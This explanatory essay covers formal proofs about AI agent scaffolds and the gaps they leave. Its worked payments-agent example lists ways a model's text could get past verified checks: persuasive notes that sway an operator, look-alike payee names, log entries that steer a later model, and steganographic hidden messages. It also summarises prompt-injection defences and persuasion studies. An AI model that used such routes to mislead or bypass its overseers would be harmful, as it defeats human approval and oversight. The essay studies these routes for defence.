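# Influence of a language model on human and machine readers outside a verified agent program

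## What is proved when the model's output is treated as arbitrary?

An AI agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and an ordinary program, which turns some of that text into actions such as opening a file or sending a payment. In 2026 several research groups published machine-checked proofs that such programs follow fixed rules whatever the model returns. The proofs cover what the program does, but not what people do after reading the model's text on approval screens and in reports, or what other models do after reading it in logs and memory files. How useful the proofs are in practice depends on how much the text can influence these readers and on where the designers draw the boundary of the proved system.

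### The program and the model

The program surrounding the model is called the scaffold, though many engineers call it a harness or framework. It builds the prompt, reads the model's reply, carries out the action specified in it and puts the result into the next prompt. When Microsoft (2026) announced a ready-made harness in July, it noted that a model by itself can only generate text.

A specification states in a formal language what a program may do. Tests compare the program with its specification only on the inputs someone chose to try, whereas a proof covers all inputs. In a machine-checked proof, software has verified every step, so a reader need not trust the person or AI system that wrote it. Work on agents repeatedly uses Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, and Dafny, a programming language that has a built-in verifier and can translate verified programs into more common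 languages. Machine-checked proofs used to take a lot of work. *Pre-QED* (2026) reports that verifying the seL4 microkernel, the small core of an operating system, took roughly twenty person-years, and argues that AI provers have moved the difficulty from how to prove things to what to prove.

Although the model is the part that people worry about, verification covers the scaffold because it is conventional software with known semantics, which the model is not. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) states that no analysis of a programming language yields anything useful about a model's output, which depends on weights, prompt and sampling. He therefore describes only the interface through which the model can act.

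Predicting what agents will do also has general limits. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, imagine an agent that runs a tool and, if the tool finishes, runs a dangerous program. Predicting whether this agent is safe means predicting whether the tool ever finishes, which is the halting problem, and no algorithm solves that in general. With limits on memory, values and running time, the question is solvable in principle, but it is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient method is known. A list of approved tools does not help if one of them is an interpreter, because the dangerous program can be passed to it as data. Franco and Gershenson add, as an abstract analogy, that a chatbot which leads a person to do something harmful uses the person as the interpreter.

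These results rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every agent, but they still allow a proof about one particular program. Franco and Gershenson show that any certification method that never certifies an unsafe agent will also fail to certify some safe one. A scaffold's author can work within this limit by writing a program simple enough for the method to handle and by keeping interpreters out of the list of actions. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) reach the same design rule through their work on proofs. They show that a short list of narrow actions gives a strong guarantee, while an interface with a general shell command is only as safe as the shell.

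### A payments agent

Take an agent that pays a company's suppliers. At each step its model returns one of four typed actions, a typed action being one of the fixed kinds of request that the scaffold accepts:

- `Read(path)`: the scaffold opens a file, for example an invoice, and puts its contents into the next prompt.
- `Propose(payee, amount)`: the scaffold shows a proposed payment on a screen, where an operator approves or rejects it.
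- `Note(text)`: the scaffold adds the text to a log. The prompt of the next run includes the end of that log.
- `Stop`: the run ends.

The model has no action for making payments, and the program sends money only when the operator approves a proposal. The verified property, P, is that for every payment the program sends, the operator approved the same payee and amount in the same run, and the amount is at most 10,000 euros.

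To prove P, Moon and Varshney assume almost nothing about the model. Their Dafny code represents it as a method, `GetActionFromLLM`, with return type `Action` and no body. The verifier therefore has to allow for any value of that type, and the rest of the program must be safe for all of them. Specialists in formal methods call this arbitrary-output assumption havoc, or demonic nondeterminism. It covers a model that works correctly, one that makes mistakes, one that follows instructions hidden in an invoice, and one that has read the scaffold's source code and tries to get around its checks. It also covers random outputs, since any random run is still a sequence of actions. Red-teaming, by contrast, gives evidence about the attacks that the testers tried, and Moon and Varshney classify safety training as, at best, a guarantee over an assumed distribution of inputs.

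The payments agent's scaffold keeps the current run number and two lists, `approved` and `paid`, both empty at the start. Each entry in either list is a triple of run number, payee and amount. When the model returns `Propose(p, a)`, the scaffold discards the proposal if *a* is larger than 10,000. Otherwise it stores *p* and *a*, displays them and waits. On approval, it adds the triple (current run, *p*, *a*) to `approved`, sends a payment with the stored values and adds the same triple to `paid`.

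In terms of the lists, P is the claim that at every point in the program's run, each entry in `paid` is also in `approved` and its amount is at most 10,000. The proof is by induction over steps. At the start `paid` is empty, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds before some step. The step must be one of the following.

| Step | Effect on the two lists | Why the claim still holds |
|---|---|---|
| `Read(path)` | None | Both lists are as before |
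| `Note(text)` | None; only the log grows | The claim does not involve the log |
| `Stop` | None; the run number goes up for the next run | Old entries keep their old run number |
| `Propose(p, a)`, with *a* above 10,000 | None | Both lists are as before |
| `Propose(p, a)`, operator rejects | None | Both lists are as before |
| `Propose(p, a)`, operator approves | The same triple enters `approved` and `paid` | Old payments keep their approvals, because `approved` never shrinks; the new payment has a matching approval and *a* passed the check |

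So the claim holds after the step as well, and therefore after any number of steps. In the proof, the model's choice determines only which row of the table applies and the values of *path*, *p*, *a* and *text*, and the argument in each row works for all values. What the model read beforehand doesn't matter, because the proof covers even the worst action it could return.

Other 2026 work on verified agents makes the same assumption. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proves its constraints for every agent and every sequence of requests, and *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses induction over the length of any trace that an adversarial model generates. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) let the model write code and rely on a type checker. Their guarantee holds for every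 program the checker accepts, regardless of what wrote it.

P is a fairly weak property. A model can propose a payment of 9,000 euros twice, for a total of 18,000, and P holds if the operator approves both. A limit on the total would be a different property, like the one in the example contract of Ciliberto and colleagues, where a travel agent's commitments may not exceed 2,000 euros in all, fees included. P would even permit a program that paid twice on one approval. The scaffold above does not do this, but anyone who needs that guarantee should add it to the specification and prove it.

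A program that refused every proposal would also satisfy P, so a safety proof for the scaffold doesn't show that the agent will get its work done. This is a practical concern. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports an experiment in which 94% of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly. That result comes from a single study and concerns runtime blocking rather than proofs of this kind, but the same concern applies to both.

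### The general theorem

The induction above covers one small program. Moon and Varshney prove a general version, in which the programmer describes the system twice, once as an abstract model small enough for a person to read and judge, and once as a concrete model that follows the real scaffold in more detail. Each model is a labelled transition system, which consists of a set of states with a starting state, a set of typed actions, a set of boundary events, and a relation that lists the possible steps. A boundary event is an external effect of the scaffold that the formal model represents, such as a payment order. If the scaffold rejects an action, the step carries a "no effect" event, so the theorem concerns what the scaffold actually emits. One action may have several possible outcomes, which lets the models represent an operator's two buttons.

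The safety policy is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) on a single step, where *s* is the state before the step, *a* is the model's action, *e* is the boundary event and *s′* is the state after the step. For the payments agent, Π requires that if *e* is a payment, then *s′* contains a matching approval from the current run and the amount is within the limit.

Refinement connects the two descriptions. It needs a relation between abstract and concrete states and another between abstract and concrete events, with three conditions:

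1. The two starting states match.
2. Whenever two states match and the concrete system takes a step on some action, the abstract system can take a step on the same action, with a matching event, and end in a matching state.
3. For each such pair of steps, if the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete one.

For the payments agent, the abstract state could hold only the run number and the two lists, while the concrete state also has the log, the open files and the contents of the screen. A `Note` changes the concrete log, but the matching abstract step changes nothing. A concrete payment order with an account number and an amount in cents matches an abstract event with only a payee and an amount.

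Theorem 3.2 states that if the abstract system satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions, and the concrete system refines the abstract one, then the concrete system satisfies its own policy at every step, whatever model is used. The proof applies to any run of the concrete system with any model, because it uses only the model's list of actions. The starting states match by condition 1, and condition 2 supplies an abstract step for each concrete step, so one can build an abstract run with exactly the same actions. The abstract system satisfies its policy for every action sequence, including this one, so every abstract step is safe. By condition 3, every concrete step is then safe too.

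*Containment Verification* describes its enforcement as holding "for every possible AI output" in the conference abstract, but for "every typed action value the AI can emit" in the paper itself. The second, narrower phrase is the accurate one. In the payments agent, `Note(text)` is a single kind of action, and the proof treats a blank note and a note of a thousand persuasive words the same way.

### The PocketFlow proof

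Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal agent framework of about a hundred lines. PocketFlow represents an agent as a graph. Each node does some work and emits an action, and the program follows the edge labeled with that action. The verified interface has four kinds of action. The proof establishes three invariants, which are statements true in every reachable state. Every file path the agent has read lies inside a configured workspace folder, every tool it has called is on an approved list, and the number of steps stays within a fixed bound. Moon and Varshney believe this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework.

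A pipeline of language models wrote the specification and proof, and Dafny checked them. A model that has seen the implementation may write a specification that merely redescribes it, so the step that derives the safety property receives only the interface and a template. Three automatic tests precede the final verification. The specification must parse and typecheck, verification must fail when the pipeline empties the proof's inductive invariant and lemmas, and verification must also fail when the pipeline inserts a plausible error into the proof.

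The pipeline ran four times, on two example agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Every path through the graphs passed all three tests, and Dafny accepted every final proof, in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. That is little effort compared with verifying seL4, but seL4 is an operating system kernel, which is far larger than a hundred-line dispatch loop. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that it is an open question whether the approach scales to frameworks with dozens of action types.

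The most instructive result is a failure in a comparison run where the pipeline had access to the implementation. The document agent needed a guard on adding documents to a reading list, but the template had no field for that effect. The pipeline left the template's nearest equivalent, the list of tool calls, unchanged at every step. The claim that every recorded tool call is on the approved list was then true only because the list of recorded calls was always empty. Dafny accepted the proof and all three tests passed, even though the reading list had no guard. With the implementation hidden, the pipeline recorded document reads as tool calls, so the claim was no longer vacuous.

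Even after verification succeeds, somebody therefore still has to check that the specification means what the system's owner wants. Translation into formal language is a weak point elsewhere too. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the correct meaning.

### From the theorem to the deployed system

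Theorem 3.2 is about transition systems. Corollary 3.3 extends the result to the running agent: if every externally visible effect of the deployed system corresponds to some boundary event in the formal model, then every such effect satisfies the policy. This premise holds only under effect exclusivity, the assumption that every external effect the agent can cause passes through the verified interface. Direct calls from other Python code, open network access or a flaw in the operating system kernel would each break that assumption. For the payments agent, a second set of bank credentials in a folder that some other tool can reach would also break it.

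Evidence from a related problem suggests that one cannot check effect exclusivity afterwards from the records. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) models in Lean a payment service whose agents may forge, replay, reorder or omit requests. It shows that without a corresponding assumption, which it calls complete mediation, a payment can bypass the service and leave the service's journal unchanged. Two histories can then have identical visible records although one contains an extra payment, and any rule that uses only those records must give both histories the same verdict. Engineers therefore have to build exclusivity into the system by isolating the agent and controlling every credential. Moon and Varshney accordingly recommend a sandbox underneath the verified scaffold, and they note that engineers audit sandboxes rather than prove them correct.

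Exclusivity is part of the trusted base, which is everything that must work as assumed, without proof, for the guarantee to hold. In Moon and Varshney's system, the rest of the trusted base consists of the policy, the relations between abstract and concrete states and events, the Dafny verifier and compiler, and the code that parses the model's raw reply into a value of type `Action`. The Dafny manual notes that programmers must write such connecting code by hand. The concrete model also differs from the Python that actually runs, since it leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults. Moon and Varshney tested the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This result is reassuring, but it does not prove that the program will always behave this way. The trusted base excludes the language model, its training and its prompts,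 as intended.

The payments agent adds one more component, the code that draws the approval screen and records the click. An entry in `approved` is only as reliable as that code. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a study of authorisation for agents with its own Lean proof, likewise notes that the proof does not show that an approval service records its ledger correctly. Even if the code is perfect, the proof of P treats the operator as an input with two values, approve and reject, so the induction also holds for an operator who approves every proposal without reading it. Moon and Varshney deliberately exclude truthfulness and manipulation from their scope.

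## Which effects of the output does the proof leave out?

This exclusion matters because the payments agent produces text at almost every step, and both people and other models read it. A reader here is any person or model that takes in the output outside the verified control flow. A sink is any place where the text comes to rest or appears, such as the approval screen or the log. The model's text can affect readers in four ways:

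- It can persuade the operator. A note in the log claims that the supplier confirmed the debt by phone and will stop deliveries tonight, and the operator approves the payment without calling anyone.
- It can mislead the display. The model proposes a payee whose name differs from a regular supplier's by one look-alike letter, and the operator approves one company while thinking of another.
- It can reach a later model through the log. On Monday the model notes that invoices from a certain firm need no checking, and Tuesday's prompt contains the note.
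- It can carry a hidden message. "Invoice 41 checked, all in order" and "All in order, invoice 41 checked" mean the same to the operator, but the choice between them passes one bit to a reader who knows the convention. This is steganography, the hiding of a message in text that looks ordinary to anyone without the key or convention.

All four effects can occur without invalidating the inductive proof of P. Three only add entries to the log. The fourth, the look-alike name, satisfies P because P compares the stored payee with itself, not with the company the operator meant.

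A note the model writes in the log on Monday cannot break P on Tuesday, because the proof covers Tuesday's model too. But the note can change which proposals reach the operator. The proof also does not cover any other agent that reads the log, such as one that prepares the monthly accounts and has its own tools.

### The display as a boundary event

How much the formal description covers depends on what its author does about the moment when text appears on a screen.

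Suppose payments are the only boundary events in the formal model. A sentence on a screen is an externally visible effect, since a person sees it, but the model has no event for it. The premise of Moon and Varshney's Corollary 3.3 is therefore false, and the corollary, taken literally, gives no result even for payments. Restricting both the premise and the conclusion to payments fixes this. The existing proof then shows that if every payment that leaves the system corresponds to a payment event, every payment satisfies the policy. This narrower claim does not cover the sentence on the screen.

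If the author instead adds an event `Show(t)` for each text *t* that the scaffold shows the operator, and a similar event for the log, the premise can be true. But the policy Π then needs a clause for `Show(t)`, and an author who doesn't intend to restrict the texts will write "true". The corollary then holds for every effect, including texts, but it establishes nothing about the texts because any text satisfies that clause.

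Between these extremes, the policy could limit a note to 200 characters, or to a fixed template with a few blanks. A program can check such rules. Moon and Varshney call them boundary-enforceable, meaning that they are conditions on the typed action, its arguments, the boundary event and the state. Whether a text misleads the operator is not such a condition, because it depends on what the company owes and what the operator will believe, and the formal state contains neither. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and manipulation for much the same reason. Judging either one requires interpreting the output, and their method leaves out interpretation by design.

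They also name two ways a deployed system can fail after Dafny has accepted the proof. In an effect-faithfulness gap, some real effect bypasses the modelled events. In a property-completeness gap, the policy does not capture what its authors intended. A formal model that omits the display has an effect-faithfulness gap. Adding `Show(t)` closes that gap, but the property-completeness gap remains if the policy is simply "true". Dafny can report a failed refinement proof, but it cannot report either gap, because both concern the relation between the formal text and something outside it.

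The problem with the document agent's unguarded reading list could also occur with text, and it would be easy to miss. Suppose the state contains a list `shown`, and the policy requires every text in `shown` to pass a filter. If no modelled step adds to the list, the requirement is true in every reachable state, whatever the real screen displays. According to Moon and Varshney, their three tests missed the problem in the document agent because they examine the structural part of the proof and not the safety claims that follow from it. They propose also checking that each safety claim applies to something in at least one reachable state. This would catch an empty `shown` but not a filter that accepts every string, since the list then fills up normally and the requirement is still true.

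The gaps also affect what the method can guarantee. In their introduction, Moon and Varshney list irreversible financial actions among the failures that an AI cannot cause through a verified layer, because every such action has to cross the boundary. But a payment to a company that is owed nothing is effectively irreversible, and the policy lets it cross the boundary if it has a matching approval and is under 10,000 euros. In their later discussion, they make the more careful claim that the layer rules out effects that violate the policy.

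### What must hold of the operator

The company aims to pay only what it owes, but P does not mention debts. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with what a system is for, has a standard way of connecting an aim like this to a statement like P. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in 1997 in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", which Zave summarizes as saying that requirements are only about the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on the paper, defines three kinds of statement. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true of the environment. A specification is something engineers can implement directly that helps achieve the requirement. Domain knowledge describes the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine".

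Jackson's *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, published two years before that paper, distinguished more sharply between requirements and specifications. A specification mentions only things that the machine shares with its environment, and it constrains only things that the machine controls. P meets both conditions because it mentions clicks and payments, which occur at the interface, and constrains only the payments. A debt comes from a contract and a delivery, neither of which the program can observe, so a statement about debts can be a requirement but not a specification.

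The three kinds of statement fit together in what requirements engineers call a satisfaction argument. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes it as {SPEC, ASM, DOM} ⊨ Req. If the machine meets its specification, the assumptions and domain properties hold, and all these statements are consistent with each other, then the requirement holds in the world. For the payments agent this becomes

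P, K ⊢ R

where R, the world requirement, is that the program sends no payment that the company does not owe. K is the reader assumption, meaning whatever must hold of the people and models that read the output if P is to imply R.

To state K precisely, let *p* be the proposal stored in the scaffold, a payee and an amount. Let *t* be all the text from the model that the operator has read by the time they answer, and let *h*(*t*, *p*) be the answer, either approve or reject. Then K is the following claim:

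For every text *t* and every proposal *p*, if *h*(*t*, *p*) = approve, then the company owes *p*.

For any payment *p* that the program sends, P implies that the operator approved *p* in the same run, so *h*(*t*, *p*) = approve for whatever text *t* they had read. K then implies that the company owes *p*. This holds for every payment the program sends, so R follows.

P still permits two payments on one approval. The company owes only the first, so P and K could both hold while R fails. The scaffold's author can close this small property-completeness gap by proving that each approval leads to at most one payment. From here on, P includes that condition.

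No such proof is available for K. The model is arbitrary, so *t* can be any string. The remaining question is what to assume about *h*.

One option is to assume nothing, as the proof of P does, but then P does not imply R. For example, suppose *h* is the function that always answers "approve", and the model proposes paying 9,000 euros to a company that has delivered nothing. The operator approves, the program pays, and P holds, but R is false.

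The other option is to assume K. Although K looks excessive, it can be weakened very little when the model is arbitrary. Suppose K fails for a single pair, a text *t*₀ and a proposal *p*₀ within the 10,000-euro limit. The proof must allow for a run that starts with an empty log and consists of `Note(t₀)` followed by `Propose(p₀)`. An operator who reads the log then approves a payment that the company does not owe. So R holds for every model exactly when K holds for every amount within the limit and every text the model can show the operator.

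This is a universal claim about a person. If notes had at most 500 characters from an alphabet of 100, there would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible notes, and an experiment might try a few thousand of them on a few dozen operators. Like red-teaming, such a test gives only what Moon and Varshney call an empirical guarantee. P holds universally, but R is only as well supported as K, so R also has only an empirical guarantee.

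K can be satisfied. If an operator never looks at the log and instead compares each proposal with signed contracts and delivery notes that the agent cannot alter, *h* does not depend on *t*. K then follows if the documents are right and the comparison is careful. A company may well decide to check payments this way, but it then has to pay someone to repeat much of the work it bought the agent to do. Nothing in the verified program makes the operator check proposals this way.

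As an alternative, Moon and Varshney would like a formal result that combines their guarantee with statistical certificates about what a model tends to write. In terms of K, the text *t* would then come from a known distribution instead of ranging over all strings, and a rare failure of the operator might be tolerable. But the conclusion would again depend on the model's behaviour, so the proof would lose its main advantage, which was independence from the model.

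Even with K in place, R covers only payments that the program sends. An operator who has read a convincing note can transfer the money by hand on the bank's website. No boundary event occurs, and effect exclusivity, on its usual reading, still holds because the agent itself had no way to reach the bank. To rule out such transfers, K would have to cover everything the operator does after reading the note, including at other desks and on other days.

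### An assumption that the output can break

Engineers have long known that correct reasoning from a false assumption can lead to harmful results. Van Lamsweerde describes a serious incident when an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. A possible cause was an implicit assumption in the braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway, which is false when the plane is aquaplaning. His running example is a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to start moving. On a hot day, the air conditioning also makes the engine speed up.

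In these cases the trouble came from the weather or from another device. The braking software did not cause the rain, and the rain was not chosen to make an assumption fail. K is more vulnerable because the machine's own text is an argument of *h*. The arbitrary-output assumption allows for a model that has found the text for which this operator gives the wrong answer.

K does not fit the definition of domain knowledge as something true without or in spite of the machine, because without the agent there would be no text to read, and the operator's judgement may hold up against some texts and not others. K fits better in van Lamsweerde's finer classification as an "expectation", an assumption that prescribes how some part of the world should behave when the machine cannot enforce it. He follows Jackson in treating people as "biddable" components, which one can instruct but not rely on to react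 predictably. He adds that expectations need special care, for instance written procedures for people to follow.

The logical problem is clear in assume-guarantee reasoning, the usual way to verify a component that depends on its surroundings. One proves that if the environment satisfies assumption A, the system satisfies guarantee G. This implication is true whenever A is false, so a system that can make A false can satisfy the implication without delivering G.

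Researchers on synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, met this problem because their tools exploit it. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) has a compact example with requests *r* and grants *g*:

(GF *r* ∧ G(*r* → X(¬*r* W *g*))) → G(*r* → X *g*)

G stands for "always", F for "eventually" and X for "in the next step", while ¬*r* W *g* means that no request comes before a grant, even if the grant never comes. The left side is the assumption that the environment keeps making requests forever but waits for a grant after each one. The right side is the guarantee that every request receives a grant in the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies the formula. After the first request, the environment must either make another without waiting for a grant or stop making requests. Both violate the assumption, so the implication is true. The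 paper accepts that a designer may want this against a purely hostile environment, but nobody wants it when the environment is the rest of the same system.

The theorem "If K, then R" has the same form. If a note leads the operator to approve a payment that the company does not owe, which is the event the company wanted to exclude, then R is false, but so is K, and the theorem is still true. Van Lamsweerde's demand for consistency rules out using K as a premise if some text does mislead this operator, because K would then contradict the facts, but someone still has to find out whether such a text exists.

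Work on synthesis also offers some protection, but only part of it carries over. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that the system cannot trivially falsify an assumption, so that at least one possible environment satisfies it. K meets this condition because an operator who ignores the log and checks the contracts would satisfy it. This may be enough for a circuit designer, since the neighbouring circuit can still be built to satisfy the assumption. But a company has to work with its existing operators, and K may not hold for them even though it would hold for an ideal one.

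*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) treats synthesis as a game between a system and its environment, and looks for positions from which the system can force the environment to break its assumptions. In an example with two robots and some doors, several of these positions had the environment's robot directly beside the system's. Revising the specification removed all such positions and still allowed a correct system. The method works because the specification lists every move the environment can make. For an operator reading free text, the corresponding list would have to include the operator's response to every possible text.

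When two programs depend on each other, an engineer can discharge an assumption about one of them by proving that it holds for every input the other can send. Discharging K this way would require proving that it holds for a person given any text.

### Defences that act only on actions

The same limit appears in defences against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document that the agent will read. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, compare seven systems that use a layer outside the model to decide which actions may go ahead, instead of relying on the model to refuse such instructions. One of them, CaMeL, tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and a deterministic interpreter checks the tags whenever the agent calls a tool. On AgentDojo, a standard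 set of tasks for testing such attacks, CaMeL solved 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded.

A layer of this kind does not protect against attacks whose payload is text. Narisetty and colleagues give the examples of a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary and an injected instruction addressed to the user. They report that CaMeL's designers explicitly list such harms as a non-goal, and they expect the undefended channel to grow as agents produce more text that people act on. Research on verified scaffolds and research on prompt injection therefore both leave out these harms.

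Harms of this kind are also easy to miss in measurements of attack success. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules, with a small open model. Average attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an adaptive attack, written with the defence in mind, succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They describe the results as preliminary and not peer reviewed, and they used one weak model and one kind of adaptive attack. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the injected goal. In one task, the user asked for a summary of the day's appointments, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to send a security code to an outside address. The agent ignored the instruction and answered correctly. If the entry had instead asked the agent to include a false appointment in the summary, the agent could have complied without another tool call,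 so Progent's rules could not have stopped it.

In some tasks, untrusted text has to influence actions, as when a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting it proposes to the calendar. CaMeL and RTBAS, another of the seven systems, then ask the user to approve the action. This step, called endorsement, explicitly marks untrusted data as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues object that it reintroduces a human judgement for attackers to target and wears users out with requests. The payments agent uses endorsement for every payment, which is why so much depends on K.

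Designers can test how much of their protection depends on the user. Narisetty and colleagues report that Progent's developers tested it against attacks with a simulated user who approves automatically, and that the attack success rate stayed between roughly 0.5% and 4.2%. This simulated user is the function *h* from the counterexample that always answers "approve". The payments agent would do badly in such a test, because with an operator who approves everything, the only protection left is the limit of 10,000 euros per payment.

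A reader can also bring untrusted content from the output back into the system. The usual threat model treats whatever the user types as trusted, but Narisetty and colleagues repeat the programmer Simon Willison's warning that an attacker can trick users into pasting untrusted content. If an operator copies a supplier's new bank details from a misleading note into the company's records, the scaffold will later read them as the company's own data.

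## Can the text of a transcript change what an operator approves?

An operator who copies bank details from a note has lost track of where the text came from. But an operator can also know that a model wrote the note, see the true payee and amount beside it, and still approve a payment because of what the note claims. Assumption K rules this out, since it holds that the operator approves only what the company owes, whatever they have read. Experiments on persuasion and AI advice are relevant to K, though they can refute it far more easily than confirm it.

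### Refuting K and confirming it

Suppose a researcher shows a group of operators a proposed payment that the company does not owe. A random half first reads a persuasive note *t*, and the other half reads a neutral note *t′*. Let *hᵢ*(*t*) be 1 if operator *i* would approve the payment after reading *t*, and 0 if they would reject it. Because the notes are assigned at random, the difference between the two approval rates estimates the average of *hᵢ*(*t*) − *hᵢ*(*t′*) over the group. If that average is positive, *hᵢ*(*t*) − *hᵢ*(*t′*) must be 1 for at least one operator. That operator would reject the payment after the neutral note and approve it after the persuasive one, so K is false for them.

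One experiment of this kind, with a sample large enough to rule out chance, therefore refutes K as a general claim about people in that job. It does not show which operators the note influenced. A company may still believe that its own staff are different, but it needs evidence for that.

Negative results give K much weaker support. If the two approval rates are equal, the note may have had no effect, or it may have made some operators more likely to approve and others suspicious. Even if operators reject all *n* false proposals in a test, their true rate of wrong approvals, *q*, may not be zero. The usual 95% upper bound on *q* comes from solving (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly 3/*n*, or about 1% for 300 proposals. That bound holds only for notes chosen the way the tester chose them, whereas K covers every string.

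### Political attitudes and donations

The largest experiments on persuasion by language models concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of them, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, exchanged messages with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. A conversation with GPT-4o raised agreement by 2.94 percentage points (41%) more than a 200-word message from the same model, so the message alone raised it by about 7 points. The payments operator reads notes and cannot reply to them, so the single-message figure is more relevant.

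The size of the effect in the study also depended on how the text was selected. An instruction to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. For a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers added a second model that scored at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn and sent the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect from about 6 points to about 9. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would reach 15.9 points, against an average of 9.4 for the conditions they tested. A test of K that used ordinary model text would miss this difference, and even picking the best of a dozen replies searches only a very small part of the set of all strings.

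*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on whether language models can out-persuade skilled people, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed a UK policy with either a person or a model, without knowing which. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, except for the random crowd workers, who could earn a £10 bonus. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they helped choose the topics.

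| Human persuaders | Shift in attitudes compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament among crowd workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models no longer outperformed the coached debaters. The slowed models still shifted attitudes about as much as those debaters did, so limiting the length of notes would probably weaken a persuasive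 log without making it harmless. The effect of a length limit alone is uncertain, because the experiment changed length and speed together and a log has no typing delay.

Participants judged accuracy poorly. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues had likewise found in the 2025 study that telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. Falsehood in itself therefore adds little to a dishonest note's persuasiveness, but a model that is free to invent facts can always supply more of them.

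In the fourth experiment of 2026, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked with a model gave 21.3 percentage points more than those who had a neutral chat, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased donations by 6.6 points. The money was real, though the sum was very small, and a person who donates has not made a mistake.

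Five to ten months after the conversation, the models' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on donations. This fading matters a great deal for elections but hardly at all for the payments agent, because it sends the money as soon as the operator clicks.

### Professionals who receive wrong advice

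Unlike a political opinion, an approval can be wrong. Medicine has good experiments on this kind of judgment, because a diagnosis also has a correct answer and doctors are trained to find it.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 real cases. One group worked alone. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists with the ranked list gave its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of assessments, depending on whether the explanation was correct. The figure was 25% to 31% with the single diagnosis and 30% with step-by-step reasoning.

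These percentages rest on few cases. Judging by its accuracy in each format, GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, and not always the same ones. Some radiologists may also have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided, and they would still count as following the advice. The size of the gap between the formats is therefore unreliable, but the results suggest that the form of a text affects how often experts accept its errors.

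Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect of wrong advice more directly, in an experiment described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* They told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The first ten ratings were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the share for very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product did not exist, and errors were probably more common than in a real one, so these figures do not carry over directly to clinics. But the readers' accuracy fell even though they saw only a category, with no argument for it, from a system that had started with ten correct ratings.

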